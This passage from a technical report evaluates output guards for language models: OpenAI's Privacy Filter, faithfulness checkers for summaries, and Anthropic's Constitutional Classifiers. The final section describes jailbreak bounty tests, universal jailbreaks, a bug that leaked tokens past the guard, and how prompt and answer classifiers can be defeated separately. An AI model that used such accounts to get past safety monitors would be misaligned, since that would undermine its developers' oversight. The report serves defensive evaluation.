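| Baseline | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| Corrected | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.942 |

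Rules had already removed some obvious labelling mistakes before the baseline score was calculated. For the corrected score, OpenAI took the passages that the filter had marked but the benchmark had not, and used another of its models, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each was personal data. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as personal data, and OpenAI stopped counting those as false alarms. Human reviewers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with every one. The correction, though limited, seems justified, and it removed about half of the apparent false alarms.

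OpenAI tried the same with the filter's apparent misses, but GPT-5.4 agreed with the human reviewers on only 85% of them, so OpenAI left them as they were. The correction could therefore raise precision but barely changed recall. It also didn't cover personal data that both the benchmark's labels and the filter had missed. The labels lacked 10,000 passages that the filter found, so they probably also lack some that it missed, and each of those would lower its true recall.

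### OpenAI's stress tests

OpenAI also built harder tests from invented sentences. One set measured how much the filter depends on a clue such as "my home landline number". Recall by category was:

| Category | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Name | 0.885 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| Web or IP address | 0.835 | 0.942 | 0.872 |
| Account number | 0.797 | 1.000 | 0.916 |
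| Secret | 0.361 | 0.708 | 0.416 |
| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.919 | 0.574 |
| Date | 0.220 | 0.894 | 0.496 |
| Address | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.368 |
| Overall | 0.584 | 0.863 | 0.705 |

Some of the misses in the first column are defensible, because a bare date does not show that it is somebody's birthday. The result for addresses is harder to excuse, because the sentences were simple and the clue was unambiguous, yet the filter found only 41% of addresses even when the clue came first. The model card also reports an overall recall of 0.956 for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 English examples, and it does not explain the difference.

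When the clue came first, recall in eleven other languages ranged from 0.715 in Turkish to 0.821 in Korean. On a different set, closer in format to the main benchmark, it ranged from 0.801 in Hausa to 0.931 in Portuguese. On ten sets of disguised or misleading examples, recall ranged from 0.631 to 0.976 and precision from 0.273 to 0.949. The average recall on those ten sets, weighted by the number of examples, was 0.77.

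The last test required one step of inference. An early sentence defines a code word for, say, an account number, and the number appears much later beside the code word. Recall fell as the distance between them grew. OpenAI suggests that the training data contained too few examples of this kind. The filter's design is probably also a cause. If each of its eight layers passes information across at most 128 tokens, according to the model card, then nothing more than 1,024 tokens away can affect the probabilities for a token. In that case, more training would not let the filter connect a number on page ten with an explanation on page one, even though it accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

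### Tests by other groups

Uppala (2026) ran the broadest outside test, reported in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, using the filter on 32 datasets in 14 languages without further training. On six of the datasets, Uppala could compare the filter with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model prompted to list all personal data in a text. A passage counted as found only if its start and end were exactly right.

| Dataset | Filter: precision | Filter: recall | Filter: F1 | Presidio: F1 | GPT-4o: F1 |
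|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron (mixed documents) | 0.464 | 0.704 | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.478 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.420 |
| Gretel (finance) | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.576 |
| SPY (medical) | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.702 |
| SPY (legal) | 0.314 | 0.814 | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.587 |

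The filter did best by far on the benchmark that OpenAI had chosen for its announcement, but its F1 of 0.855 was still below the 0.960 that OpenAI reported. Much of the difference comes from scoring, since OpenAI's figure falls to 0.926 when OpenAI counts whole passages. OpenAI had also cleaned the labels and left out the categories that the filter doesn't cover.

Recall is a better guide than F1 for an operator who wants to stop outputs. GPT-4o's F1 score fell because it returned slightly too much or too little text, which makes no difference if the guard blocks the whole reply. On the medical texts, GPT-4o's recall was 0.949 and the filter's was 0.818, so the filter missed more than three times as many items. Current general models would probably miss fewer than GPT-4o, but they cost more to run than the filter, and most would require the operator to send the text outside its own systems.

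*GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) reports lower figures for the filter on a smaller sample of the same medical and legal collection, with 100 documents of each type. The filter had a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.25 on the legal documents, and a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.27 on the medical ones. The paper's own detector, a version of GLiNER2 trained on personal data, had a recall of 0.72 on the legal documents and 0.68 on the medical ones, with a precision of about 0.35 on both.

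These researchers were testing a competitor's product, but their scoring was also stricter. They required the right category as well as the exact boundaries, while Uppala describes matching only on position. That may explain why Uppala found a higher recall on the same collection, above 0.8 and close to the 0.795 that OpenAI reports. A guard that blocks or masks everything it finds doesn't need the right category, so an operator would probably get a recall closer to the higher figures. At that recall, about one item in five still gets through.

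Zaratiana and colleagues call these texts naturally occurring, but OpenAI and Uppala call them synthetic. If they are synthetic, all the recall figures in the table above come from invented data.

### Real misses and disagreements

A detector can lose points because it overlooks something or because its developers and the people who labelled the test disagree about what to mark. The SPY dataset shows how much such disagreement can affect scores. Its labels cover only the person who wrote the medical or legal question, so if the writer mentions a brother by name and the filter marks it, that counts as a false positive. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filter on a tenth of the training texts, precision rose from 0.414 to 0.963 and recall from 0.795 to 0.960. The original filter could evidently recognise names but had learned a different rule about whose names to mark.

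The low recall on financial documents has a similar cause, at least in part. Uppala attributes it to employers' names and descriptions of benefits, and the filter has no category for either.

The filter is probably weaker outside English, but there is little evidence that its performance collapses. Uppala reports F1 scores of 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian and advises against using the filter on non-Latin scripts. These scores come from a dataset of people's names in general, encyclopedic text, not from personal data. The filter is meant to mark private persons, so it would be correct to leave a head of state unmarked. Script is also a doubtful explanation, because Italian and Portuguese, which use Latin script, scored 0.05 and 0.07 on the same dataset, while Hindi, which does not, scored 0.27. OpenAI's own tests, on sentences that did contain personal data, found a recall of 0.86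 in Arabic and 0.89 in Russian.

Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel two benchmarks from a written definition of each type of identifier, and the relabelled data help separate the two kinds of error. Relabelling removed between 59% and 86% of the original labels in five categories of one benchmark, including credit card and passport numbers. The surrounding text named the type of number, with a word such as "passport" or its equivalent, in only 0.24% of the examples that lost their label, but in 54% of those that kept it.

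If a detector overlooks an item, it is most likely a real miss when both sets of labels mark that item. Among English items marked in both sets, a detector from NVIDIA found 66% of credit card, social security and tax numbers. Where the two sets differ, the new labels are not always better. Two language models reviewed samples of the removed labels, and one supported the removal in 68% of cases and the other in 72%.

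Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco and built a competing detector, could evaluate OpenAI's filter only on email addresses and phone numbers, because its other categories did not match theirs. Under the same limit on false alarms as every other detector, it found 99% of the email addresses in both benchmarks. It found 95% of the phone numbers in one and 87% in the other. These figures differed by at most half a percentage point between the old and new labels, so errors in the original labels don't explain the missed phone numbers. Some of the missed numbers belong to organisations, but Hsu and Berlin do not report how many. Both sets of labels seem to include organisations' numbers, while the filter's definition of a private phone number excludes them.

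On present evidence, the filter's clearest real misses are in OpenAI's own stress test. The filter overlooked most of the addresses, even though the clue was explicit and the test's designers and the filter's trainers used the same definition of an address.

### The condition the filter checks

An operator might install the filter to enforce the postcondition "the output contains no personal data", but the filter checks whether the output contains anything that resembles the passages marked in its training data. Those labels reflect OpenAI's decisions about which facts matter and whose facts they are. They include passwords, which many people wouldn't call personal data, but have no category for illness, religion, sex or occupation. The filter therefore has no label for the daughter's cancer treatment in the kettle record, though most people would consider that personal data.

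The written definitions don't fully determine the filter's behaviour either. OpenAI defines a private date as a date of birth or another date or time that identifies a private person. But in the example that accompanied the release, the filter masks a product's launch date in a business email. It also masks a project file number as an account number. If a company ran its email assistant's replies through the filter, customers who asked about a launch date could receive a reply with the date masked.

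*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, August edition) states that changing the filter's policy requires further fine-tuning. A judge, by contrast, takes its policy from a prompt, and GLiNER2-PII takes a list of categories with each text. The adjustments in the filter's decoder make it more or less cautious about its eight categories but cannot add new ones. OpenAI has fine-tuned a version that distinguishes private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence.

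Fine-tuning may not need many examples. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older language model, on examples from PII-Masking-300k, and it outperformed the filter after 500. On the French, German and Spanish customer-support data, 100 examples were enough. But on SPY's medical texts, the same model barely beat the filter even with all the training data, with an F1 of only 0.477. OpenAI's figure of 0.96 for its own fine-tuned filter covers the medical and legal texts together and counts tokens, so the two results are hard to compare. An operator can't tell from either result how much labelling another task would need, and would have to set aside some labelled outputs for testing to find out.

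### Use on real conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. OpenAI says a Privacy Filter model removes personal information first, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The company acknowledged to Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that sensitive details can still get through.

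Neither article gives a miss rate, and none of the evaluations above measured one on real conversations. Hsu and Berlin ran the filter on 100,000 real conversations, but only to set its limit on false alarms. The benchmarks are a poor substitute because people who type to a chatbot don't introduce each fact with a clear label, and they may mention an address once and refer back to it several pages later. OpenAI's stress tests suggest that both habits lower recall, but the size of the drop in ordinary chats is unknown.

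A lower miss rate would solve only part of the problem. Cox points out that many people use ChatGPT as a therapist. Even if the filter masks every name in a conversation, as its labels require, the contractor can still read about the user's marriage or illness. Constantin adds that contractors sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, including where the person may live. Such details could help a contractor identify the user.

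### Labels from a GPT-5 model

To train the filter, OpenAI had a model from its GPT-5 family label public data that had no labels, using two prompt formats and two levels of reasoning. Comparing the four sets of answers can expose occasional mistakes, but is much less likely to expose mistakes the model makes under every prompt.

The filter could therefore share errors with the model it guards. Suppose the GPT-5 model consistently missed a certain kind of identifier, such as a regional form of patient number. It would leave those numbers unlabelled, and the filter would learn to treat them as background. An assistant built on a related model might also fail to recognise such a number as personal and include it in a letter, which the filter would pass. The filter's average recall on a benchmark could still be high if the benchmark contained few of these numbers or didn't label them.

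Whether this happens in practice is an open question. Researchers have measured shared errors between general language models, but none of the evaluations above did so for the filter and a model it might guard. OpenAI also doesn't state what share of the labels came from GPT-5. The human check of GPT-5.4's decisions can't answer the question, because it covered only passages that the filter had marked. A direct test would collect leaks from GPT-5 models and from unrelated ones, have people label them, and compare the filter's miss rates on the two groups. Both groups would need similar types of leaks, because otherwise a difference in miss rates might only reflect a different mix of names and numbers.

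Switching to one of the rival detectors might not avoid the problem. Hsu and Berlin trained their detector on 1.12 million examples labelled by GPT-5 Mini. Zaratiana and colleagues trained theirs on 4,910 texts that a large language model wrote and labelled, and no person validated them.

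## "The summary is faithful": two models against the human labels

The detectors in the previous section learned from labels that other models had written. The usual alternative is labels written by people, but people also miss errors and disagree about what counts as one, and research on faithful summaries has run into both problems. In one experiment, two language models checked more than 1,800 summaries that people had already labelled, and reviewers then looked at cases where the models disagreed with the labels. When both models contradicted a label, the reviewers usually sided with the models. The reviewers also found violations that both models had missed, so the experiment gives some idea of how much a second guard adds.

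### Faithful and true

A summary is faithful if its source supports every claim in it. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A claim is unfaithful if it contradicts the document, misrepresents it, or can't be confirmed or ruled out from it.

Faithfulness is separate from whether the claim is true in the world, which *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) calls factuality. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle writes that her daughter's chemotherapy starts on Monday, but it starts on Tuesday. A faithful summary says Monday, and one that says Tuesday is unfaithful even though it is true. The scoring guide in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of how models summarise documents that contain false claims, also requires a faithful summary to repeat the false claim, and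 with the same confidence. If the document says that a study "proved" something, a summary that weakens this is not fully faithful.

The distinction matters for guards because a language model has learned many facts that aren't in the source. A judge may stop a faithful summary of a mistaken document. It may also pass a summary that adds a fact missing from the article, such as the name of a city's mayor, because the name matches its training data. The guarded model probably drew the name from its own training data, so the two models could easily share this error.

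### Checking claim by claim

The usual check splits the summary into claims, compares each claim with the source and combines the verdicts. *RH-RAG* (2026), a system that writes long documents from private sources, is a typical example. It drops sentences that are only transitions. A language model with 7 billion parameters splits the rest into single facts and replaces pronouns with names, so that each fact makes sense on its own. The system then finds five source passages for each fact, and a small classifier marks the fact as supported, unsupported or contradicted.

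In the kettle record, this would produce roughly four claims: the kettle arrived cracked, the customer wants her money back, she wants it before Monday, and her daughter starts cancer treatment that day. The second is wrong because she asked for a replacement. Under a strict rule, one unsupported claim is enough to stop the summary.

The strict rule follows from the definition of faithfulness, but it makes false alarms add up. If the checker wrongly flags a share f of faithful sentences, and its errors are independent, it stops this share of faithful summaries with n sentences:

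1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False alarm rate per sentence | 3 sentences | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 14% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 18% | 45% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |

A checker that wrongly flags one faithful sentence in fifty stops nearly a fifth of faithful ten-sentence summaries. In practice the errors probably cluster in difficult documents, so the checker would stop fewer summaries than this.

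The miss rate, by contrast, is slightly lower for whole summaries than for sentences. Suppose that one sentence in a ten-sentence summary is unfaithful, and that the checker misses 20% of unfaithful sentences and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The summary passes only if the checker misses the unfaithful sentence and flags none of the other nine, which happens 0.20 × 0.98⁹ = 17% of the time. The rate is below 20% because a false alarm on a faithful sentence sometimes blocks a bad summary. This helps little if the system sends the summary back for revision, since the model would then rewrite a sentence that was already correct.

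Some systems relax the rule to reduce false alarms. *RH-RAG* accepts a section if the checker finds at least 80% of its claims supported, and otherwise looks for more evidence and revises the section, up to three times. The kettle record would fail with 75%, but one more accurate claim would bring it to 80% and it would pass, and the customer would still get a refund she didn't ask for. Under this rule, even a perfect checker passes a section with two false claims in ten.

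No combination of the verdicts can reveal what a summary leaves out. *CHI* (2026), which proposes a different measure of summary quality, describes a financial summary that reports a rise in income to $22.9 billion but omits the source's disclosure about loan losses. MiniCheck, a small and widely used faithfulness checker, gives the summary a perfect score because the source supports every sentence. MiniCheck also gave a perfect score to 7 of the 16 summarising systems in the comparison. An operator who worries about omissions needs another postcondition that takes the important points from the source and checks whether the summary contains them.

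How much splitting helps seems to depend on what the checker would otherwise receive. Two groups ran the same version of MiniCheck on RAGTruth, a collection of responses by six language models in which people marked every unsupported passage. A third of its test responses are summaries, and the rest answer questions or turn structured data into text. *MuninAI* (2026) applied the checker claim by claim to 120 responses and reports an AUROC of 0.950 on question answering and 0.708 and 0.723 on the other two tasks. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave it whole responses, and its AUROC ranged from 0.490 to 0.605 across the three tasks, which is close to guessing. *MuninAI*'s sample is small, but the difference between the two sets of results is large. Si and colleagues, by contrast, found that further splitting barely changed the scores of ten checkers, including MiniCheck.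 Their test items were already presented as claims, so there was probably little left to split.

### Two models and 1,800 labelled summaries

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of news summaries by older systems. In SummEval, three experts scored each of 1,600 summaries for consistency with the article, and a summary counts as faithful only if all three gave it 5 out of 5. In QAGS-C, three experts judged each sentence of 235 summaries, and a summary counts as faithful only if at least two of the three accepted every sentence. By these labels, 18.4% of the SummEval summaries and 51.9% of the QAGS-C summaries were unfaithful.

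The guards were GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two small models from 2025, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each received the article and the whole summary, not split into claims, with a prompt that defined a hallucination as information the article doesn't support. The guard had to give a reason and then quote the first unsupported phrase it found, or answer "none".

| Agreement | QAGS-C | SummEval |
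|---|---|---|
| Between the two models | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini with the labels | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemini with the labels | 87.7% | 86.9% |

The models agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the labels. This could mean that the labels contain mistakes which both models avoided, or that the models make the same mistakes.

To find out, two of the researchers reviewed all 41 QAGS-C summaries on which the label and the two models were not unanimous, and the first 100 of 242 such summaries in SummEval. The published percentages convert into these counts of how often the reviewers upheld the verdict that contradicted the label:

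| Verdict against the label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models: unfaithful | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Both models: faithful | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone: unfaithful | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone: faithful | 0 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
| Gemini alone: unfaithful | 6 of 6 | 20 of 25 |
| Gemini alone: faithful | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (87%). Both models were wrong in the other 6 cases on QAGS-C and 8 on SummEval. Five of the 6 and all 8 were missed violations, where both models accepted a summary that was labeled unfaithful and that the reviewers also judged unfaithful.

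Joint alarms were much more reliable than joint approvals. Across the two collections, the reviewers upheld 43 of the 44 alarms that both models raised against the label, but only 27 of the 40 joint approvals that went against it. These rates cover only disputed cases, so they don't apply to summaries in general. They do suggest that, for a doubtful summary, agreement between two models is weaker evidence for passing it than for stopping it.

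### What the second model added

The QAGS-C counts are complete enough to give miss rates, if the labels that nobody disputed are correct. The review left 132 unfaithful summaries and 103 faithful ones. GPT-5 Mini missed 22 of the 132, or 17%, and Gemini missed 8, or 6%. Both models wrongly flagged the same faithful summary and no others. (The same method reproduces the revised accuracies that Atasoy and colleagues report for QAGS-C, 90.2% and 96.2%. Their revised figures for SummEval, about 91% for each model, are lower than their own counts imply.)

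An operator who ran Gemini alone would have let 8 unfaithful summaries through. Adding GPT-5 Mini, and stopping whatever either model flagged, would have reduced this to 5 without any new false alarms. GPT-5 Mini catches 83% of violations overall, so if the two models' errors had been independent, it would have caught six or seven of Gemini's 8 misses, but it caught only 3. In the reviewed part of SummEval, it caught 4 of Gemini's 12 misses. The numbers are small, but in both collections GPT-5 Mini did worst on the unfaithful summaries that Gemini missed, which are the ones a second guard is needed for.

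The true overlap may be larger, because the review was not blind. The reviewers saw the original label, both models' reasons and the phrases the models quoted, so they knew when the models agreed. A quoted phrase with an explanation is persuasive. The reviewers also used their own ideas of what a hallucination is.

The procedure for settling disagreements also favoured the models. The reviewers initially disagreed on 5 of the 41 QAGS-C cases and 17 of the 100 from SummEval. They discussed these, and if they still disagreed, the case was settled by a majority vote in which the original label, the two models and the two reviewers each counted once. Because the reviewers were split in every such vote, two models that agreed with each other always had one reviewer on their side and therefore a majority. Atasoy and colleagues do not report how many cases went to a vote.

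Nobody rechecked the summaries on which the label and both models agreed. On QAGS-C, all three accepted 96 summaries. Any error among them would be another violation that both models missed, and five would double the count. A blind review that included a sample of these summaries would give a much better estimate.

### When most of the sentences are right

People may accept some summaries they shouldn't. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators who give one label to a whole summary tend to accept it if most of its sentences are right. They had five open-weight language models judge each sentence in four collections of labelled summaries. They then scored each summary by its lowest sentence verdict, as the strict rule requires, and by the average of its verdicts. If people applied the strict rule, their labels should follow the lowest verdict more closely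 than the average.

In two of the collections, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the labels correlated more strongly with the average verdict than with the lowest for all five judges. With Qwen3-32B, the largest judge, the correlation on HaluEval was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest. In the other two collections, the average correlated more strongly for three of the five judges. An inaccurate judge would produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm changes the lowest verdict completely and the average only a little. Zhang and colleagues derived how accurate a judge must be for the comparison to hold, and all five met the requirement.

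Their direct check is easier to interpret. They looked for summaries that people had accepted but that had at least one sentence all five judges flagged. An annotator read up to 25 of these summaries per collection and decided whether those sentences were unfaithful.

| Collection | Sentences per summary | Accepted summaries with a sentence flagged by every judge | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
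|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unfaithful, so the labels do miss real errors. The other 17 were faithful or too unclear to judge, which means five models can also agree on a false alarm.

Averaging may not be the main reason for the hidden errors. It should matter most in long summaries, where one bad sentence is easily outweighed, yet AggreFact-Other has the shortest summaries and by far the most suspicious labels. Many of the errors in HaluEval were leftover website text, such as navigation links, which an annotator might ignore. The QAGS-C annotators judged one sentence at a time, so they couldn't average over a summary, and reviewers still found unfaithful summaries among those the annotators had accepted. However,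 Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern within sentences, where people accepted a sentence even though one part of it had no support.

Human labels can be more consistent than this. For *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, two researchers sorted errors into types such as wrong numbers, wrong times and invented events. Their agreement beyond chance ranged by type from 0.82 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. This agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but both could still have missed the same error.

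The labels matter to an operator because they determine which guard looks best. If the annotators let one false sentence pass in an otherwise accurate summary, catching it counts as a false alarm, and a more lenient guard scores higher. If the postcondition is that the source supports every claim, the operator should test guards on labels that people assigned to each claim.

The study also checked the judges' verdicts on 492 single sentences against labels from an annotator who had not seen those verdicts. Qwen3-32B was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. Llama 3.1 8B was the least accurate and reached 29% on AggreFact-Other. These rates combine misses and false alarms. DiverSumm summaries average 8.5 sentences, and a judge with a 10% error rate would get at least one sentence wrong in about 59% of summaries of that length. These models are small by current standards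 and larger ones should do better, but a guard that uses the strict rule needs a per-sentence error rate far below 10%.

### How much the wording matters

Atasoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 Mini used a narrower definition of hallucination than Gemini did, and that a more detailed prompt would have brought the two closer. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how wording affects Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. They compared a generic question about whether the response showed a named failure, in this case an unsupported claim, with more targeted questions that explained what the label meant, some with definitions and examples. They chose the best targeted approach on half of the items and tested it on the other half.

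On 300 responses to RAGTruth tasks, the generic question reached an AUROC of 0.788 and the targeted approach reached 0.880. Only part of this gain came from the wording, since the generic question reached 0.826 when Jev could choose between "yes", "no" and "undetermined".

The gain is also hard to interpret because the labels were GPT-4o's verdicts on new responses by Llama 3.2 3B, not RAGTruth's human labels. One of the candidate questions was based on the prompt that GPT-4o had followed, and such a question can agree better with GPT-4o without finding more real violations. On three other faithfulness tests, where the labels came from known correct answers, targeted questions raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.792 on one and lowered it on the other two, from 0.886 to 0.879 and from 0.859 to 0.854. Across 36 benchmarks for many kinds of failure, the median gain over the best generic version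 was 0.006, too small to distinguish from zero.

An operator should therefore try a few wordings on labelled outputs but not expect much from them. The operator should also choose the wording on one set of examples and measure it on another. Guo and colleagues found that picking the best targeted question on the test items would have exaggerated its AUROC by a median of 0.008, more than the gain.

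### Reading a second model's activations

A model's activations may be more informative than its answer. Most probes use the guarded model's own activations, so developers cannot build one if that model's maker keeps them private. Rathmayr and colleagues avoided this by having a separate model, the observer, read the source, the question and the finished response. The probe averages the observer's activations over the words of the response, condenses them to 512 numbers, and uses these to compute the probability that the response contains something unsupported. The observer writes nothing, and a single probe can check responses from any model.

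They fitted probes for four observer models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 15,090 human-labeled RAGTruth responses and tested them on 2,700 others. The ranges below cover all four observers.

| Task | AUROC of the probes |
|---|---|
| Turning data into text | 0.861–0.880 |
| Answering questions | 0.858–0.870 |
| Summaries | 0.770–0.838 |
| All tasks together | 0.879–0.894 |

Summaries were the hardest task for every observer. Length does not explain the difficulty, and the study offers no other explanation. The combined figure across tasks overstates performance on summaries. It is as high as the best result on any single task, probably because some tasks produce more violations than others, so a probe can raise its combined score by telling the tasks apart.

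The researchers also asked the four observers directly whether any part of the response lacked support, and used the probability of "yes" as a score. The AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. Llama 3.1 8B's answers did worse than guessing, although a probe on its activations reached 0.888. Evidently the activations contained information that the answers did not reflect. But the probe was trained on 15,000 labelled examples, while the question included none, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of activations over answers.

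LettuceDetect is a fairer comparison, because it is a classifier trained on the same labels but reads only the text. Its large version reached 0.864, slightly below the probes. Averaging its score with the best probe's gave 0.924, higher than either alone. The two methods must therefore err on partly different responses, which makes them more useful together than two guards that make the same mistakes. A newer LettuceDetect with 2 billion parameters, from *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), nearly matches the combination on F1, with 0.818 against 0.820.

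All these figures come from test data in which 35% of responses were violations. On responses from the two models that produced violations about 10% of the time, the probe's F1 at its default threshold fell to 0.40. Current models probably make fewer of these errors than the models in RAGTruth, so 0.40 may be a better estimate of how the probe would perform on them.

### Newer checkers and newer summaries

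Small dedicated checkers have caught up with large general models on the standard tests. Si and colleagues built FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter checker that writes a short explanation with each verdict. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and other models on 12 sets of labelled claims, four of which come from summaries. Each score below is the average of the F1 for faithful claims and the F1 for unfaithful ones, in percent.

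| Source of the summaries | FaithLens | MiniCheck | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, CNN and Daily Mail | 84.9 | 70.0 | 87.9 |
| News, BBC (XSum) | 79.0 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Interviews | 85.1 | 74.3 | 85.4 |
| Meetings | 87.2 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| All 12 sets | 86.4 | 80.7 | 86.1 |

Checking 1,200 items cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and about 15 dollars with GPT-5.2. Both models may do worse in real use than their scores suggest, because they were tested on a cleaned version of the data. An earlier team found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had wrong labels. Removing the wrong labels makes the test fairer, but a live guard still has to judge ambiguous cases.

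Scores are much lower on FaithBench, a set of summaries by various language models, chosen because the summaries tend to defeat detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that the best detector tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a balanced accuracy of 68.8% on it. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of faithful summaries the detector passes, so a coin toss would score 50%. Newer models would probably do better, but it is unclear by how much.

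Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the related task of deciding whether an agent's record of its work was faithful to its instructions and to what its tools had returned. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, counting each answer of "uncertain" as half correct. The best model reached about 84% on false statements inserted into encyclopedia passages and answers to factual questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models can often spot a false fact from memory, while a faithfulness check requires them to keep track of everything in the record. Other models had inserted the errors on purpose, so agents' real mistakes could be easier or harder to find.

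None of these evaluations measures how often a checker misses errors in summaries written by 2026 models. The leaderboard run by Vectara, which sells a faithfulness checker, comes closest in the models it covers. It has had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other recent models summarise a private set of articles, and it counts a summary as a hallucination if Vectara's own checker scores it below 0.5. The resulting rate includes the checker's false alarms and leaves out the errors it misses. A model could therefore improve its rank by making fewer errors or by making errors that the checker doesn't recognise.

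## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a guard tested by people trying to get past it

The unfaithful summaries in the previous section were accidents, but a guard against harmful content also faces users who want a violation to get through. They write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. They can try many prompts and reuse one that works. A guard that misses 1% of ordinary violations may therefore miss nearly all of those from a determined attacker.

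Anthropic has built several versions of a guard called Constitutional Classifiers and paid people to break them. The guard is mainly meant to stop the company's model, Claude, from giving real help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The 2025 system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what content to allow and what to block. It allows explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Anthropic's blog post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The allowed categories are meant to limit false alarms, which are most likely on harmless questions close to a forbidden topic.

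The researchers then turned the list into training data. A version of Claude without safety training wrote requests in every category and answers to them, and a language model removed any refusals among the answers. The team expanded the set by rephrasing and translating the examples, had a model write new attacks based on known ones, and added harmless material. To change the policy, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples, but it must then retrain the guard.

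The 2025 guard consisted of two fine-tuned language models. One read the user's prompt and could refuse it before Claude answered. The other read only the answer, while Claude was still writing it. After each token it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer if that estimate passed a threshold. Users could read the answer as it appeared, but the guard couldn't remove words they had already seen.

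In the first large test, 183 active participants attacked a prototype over two months. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a bug in the program around the guard, which had released up to 128 tokens after the guard flagged the answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to use.

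A later version was much more practical to use. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The guard cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%, so it missed about 5% of the attacks that Claude's own training had failed to stop.

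Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got at least one answer spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge, over more than 300,000 chats. The guard held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the guard unchanged all week. Even so, the result shows that a 5% miss rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how well a guard will withstand people who can adapt.

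### Reading the answer with the question

Anthropic kept testing the 2025 design and found a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. A prompt and its answer could each look harmless alone but be harmful together.

The same thing can happen with privacy. Suppose someone asks the shop's assistant from the kettle example whether the customer's daughter has cancer, and it replies, "Yes, since March." A detector given only the reply finds no mention of a person or an illness. It needs the question as well to recognize the disclosure, because the reply's meaning depends on what was asked.

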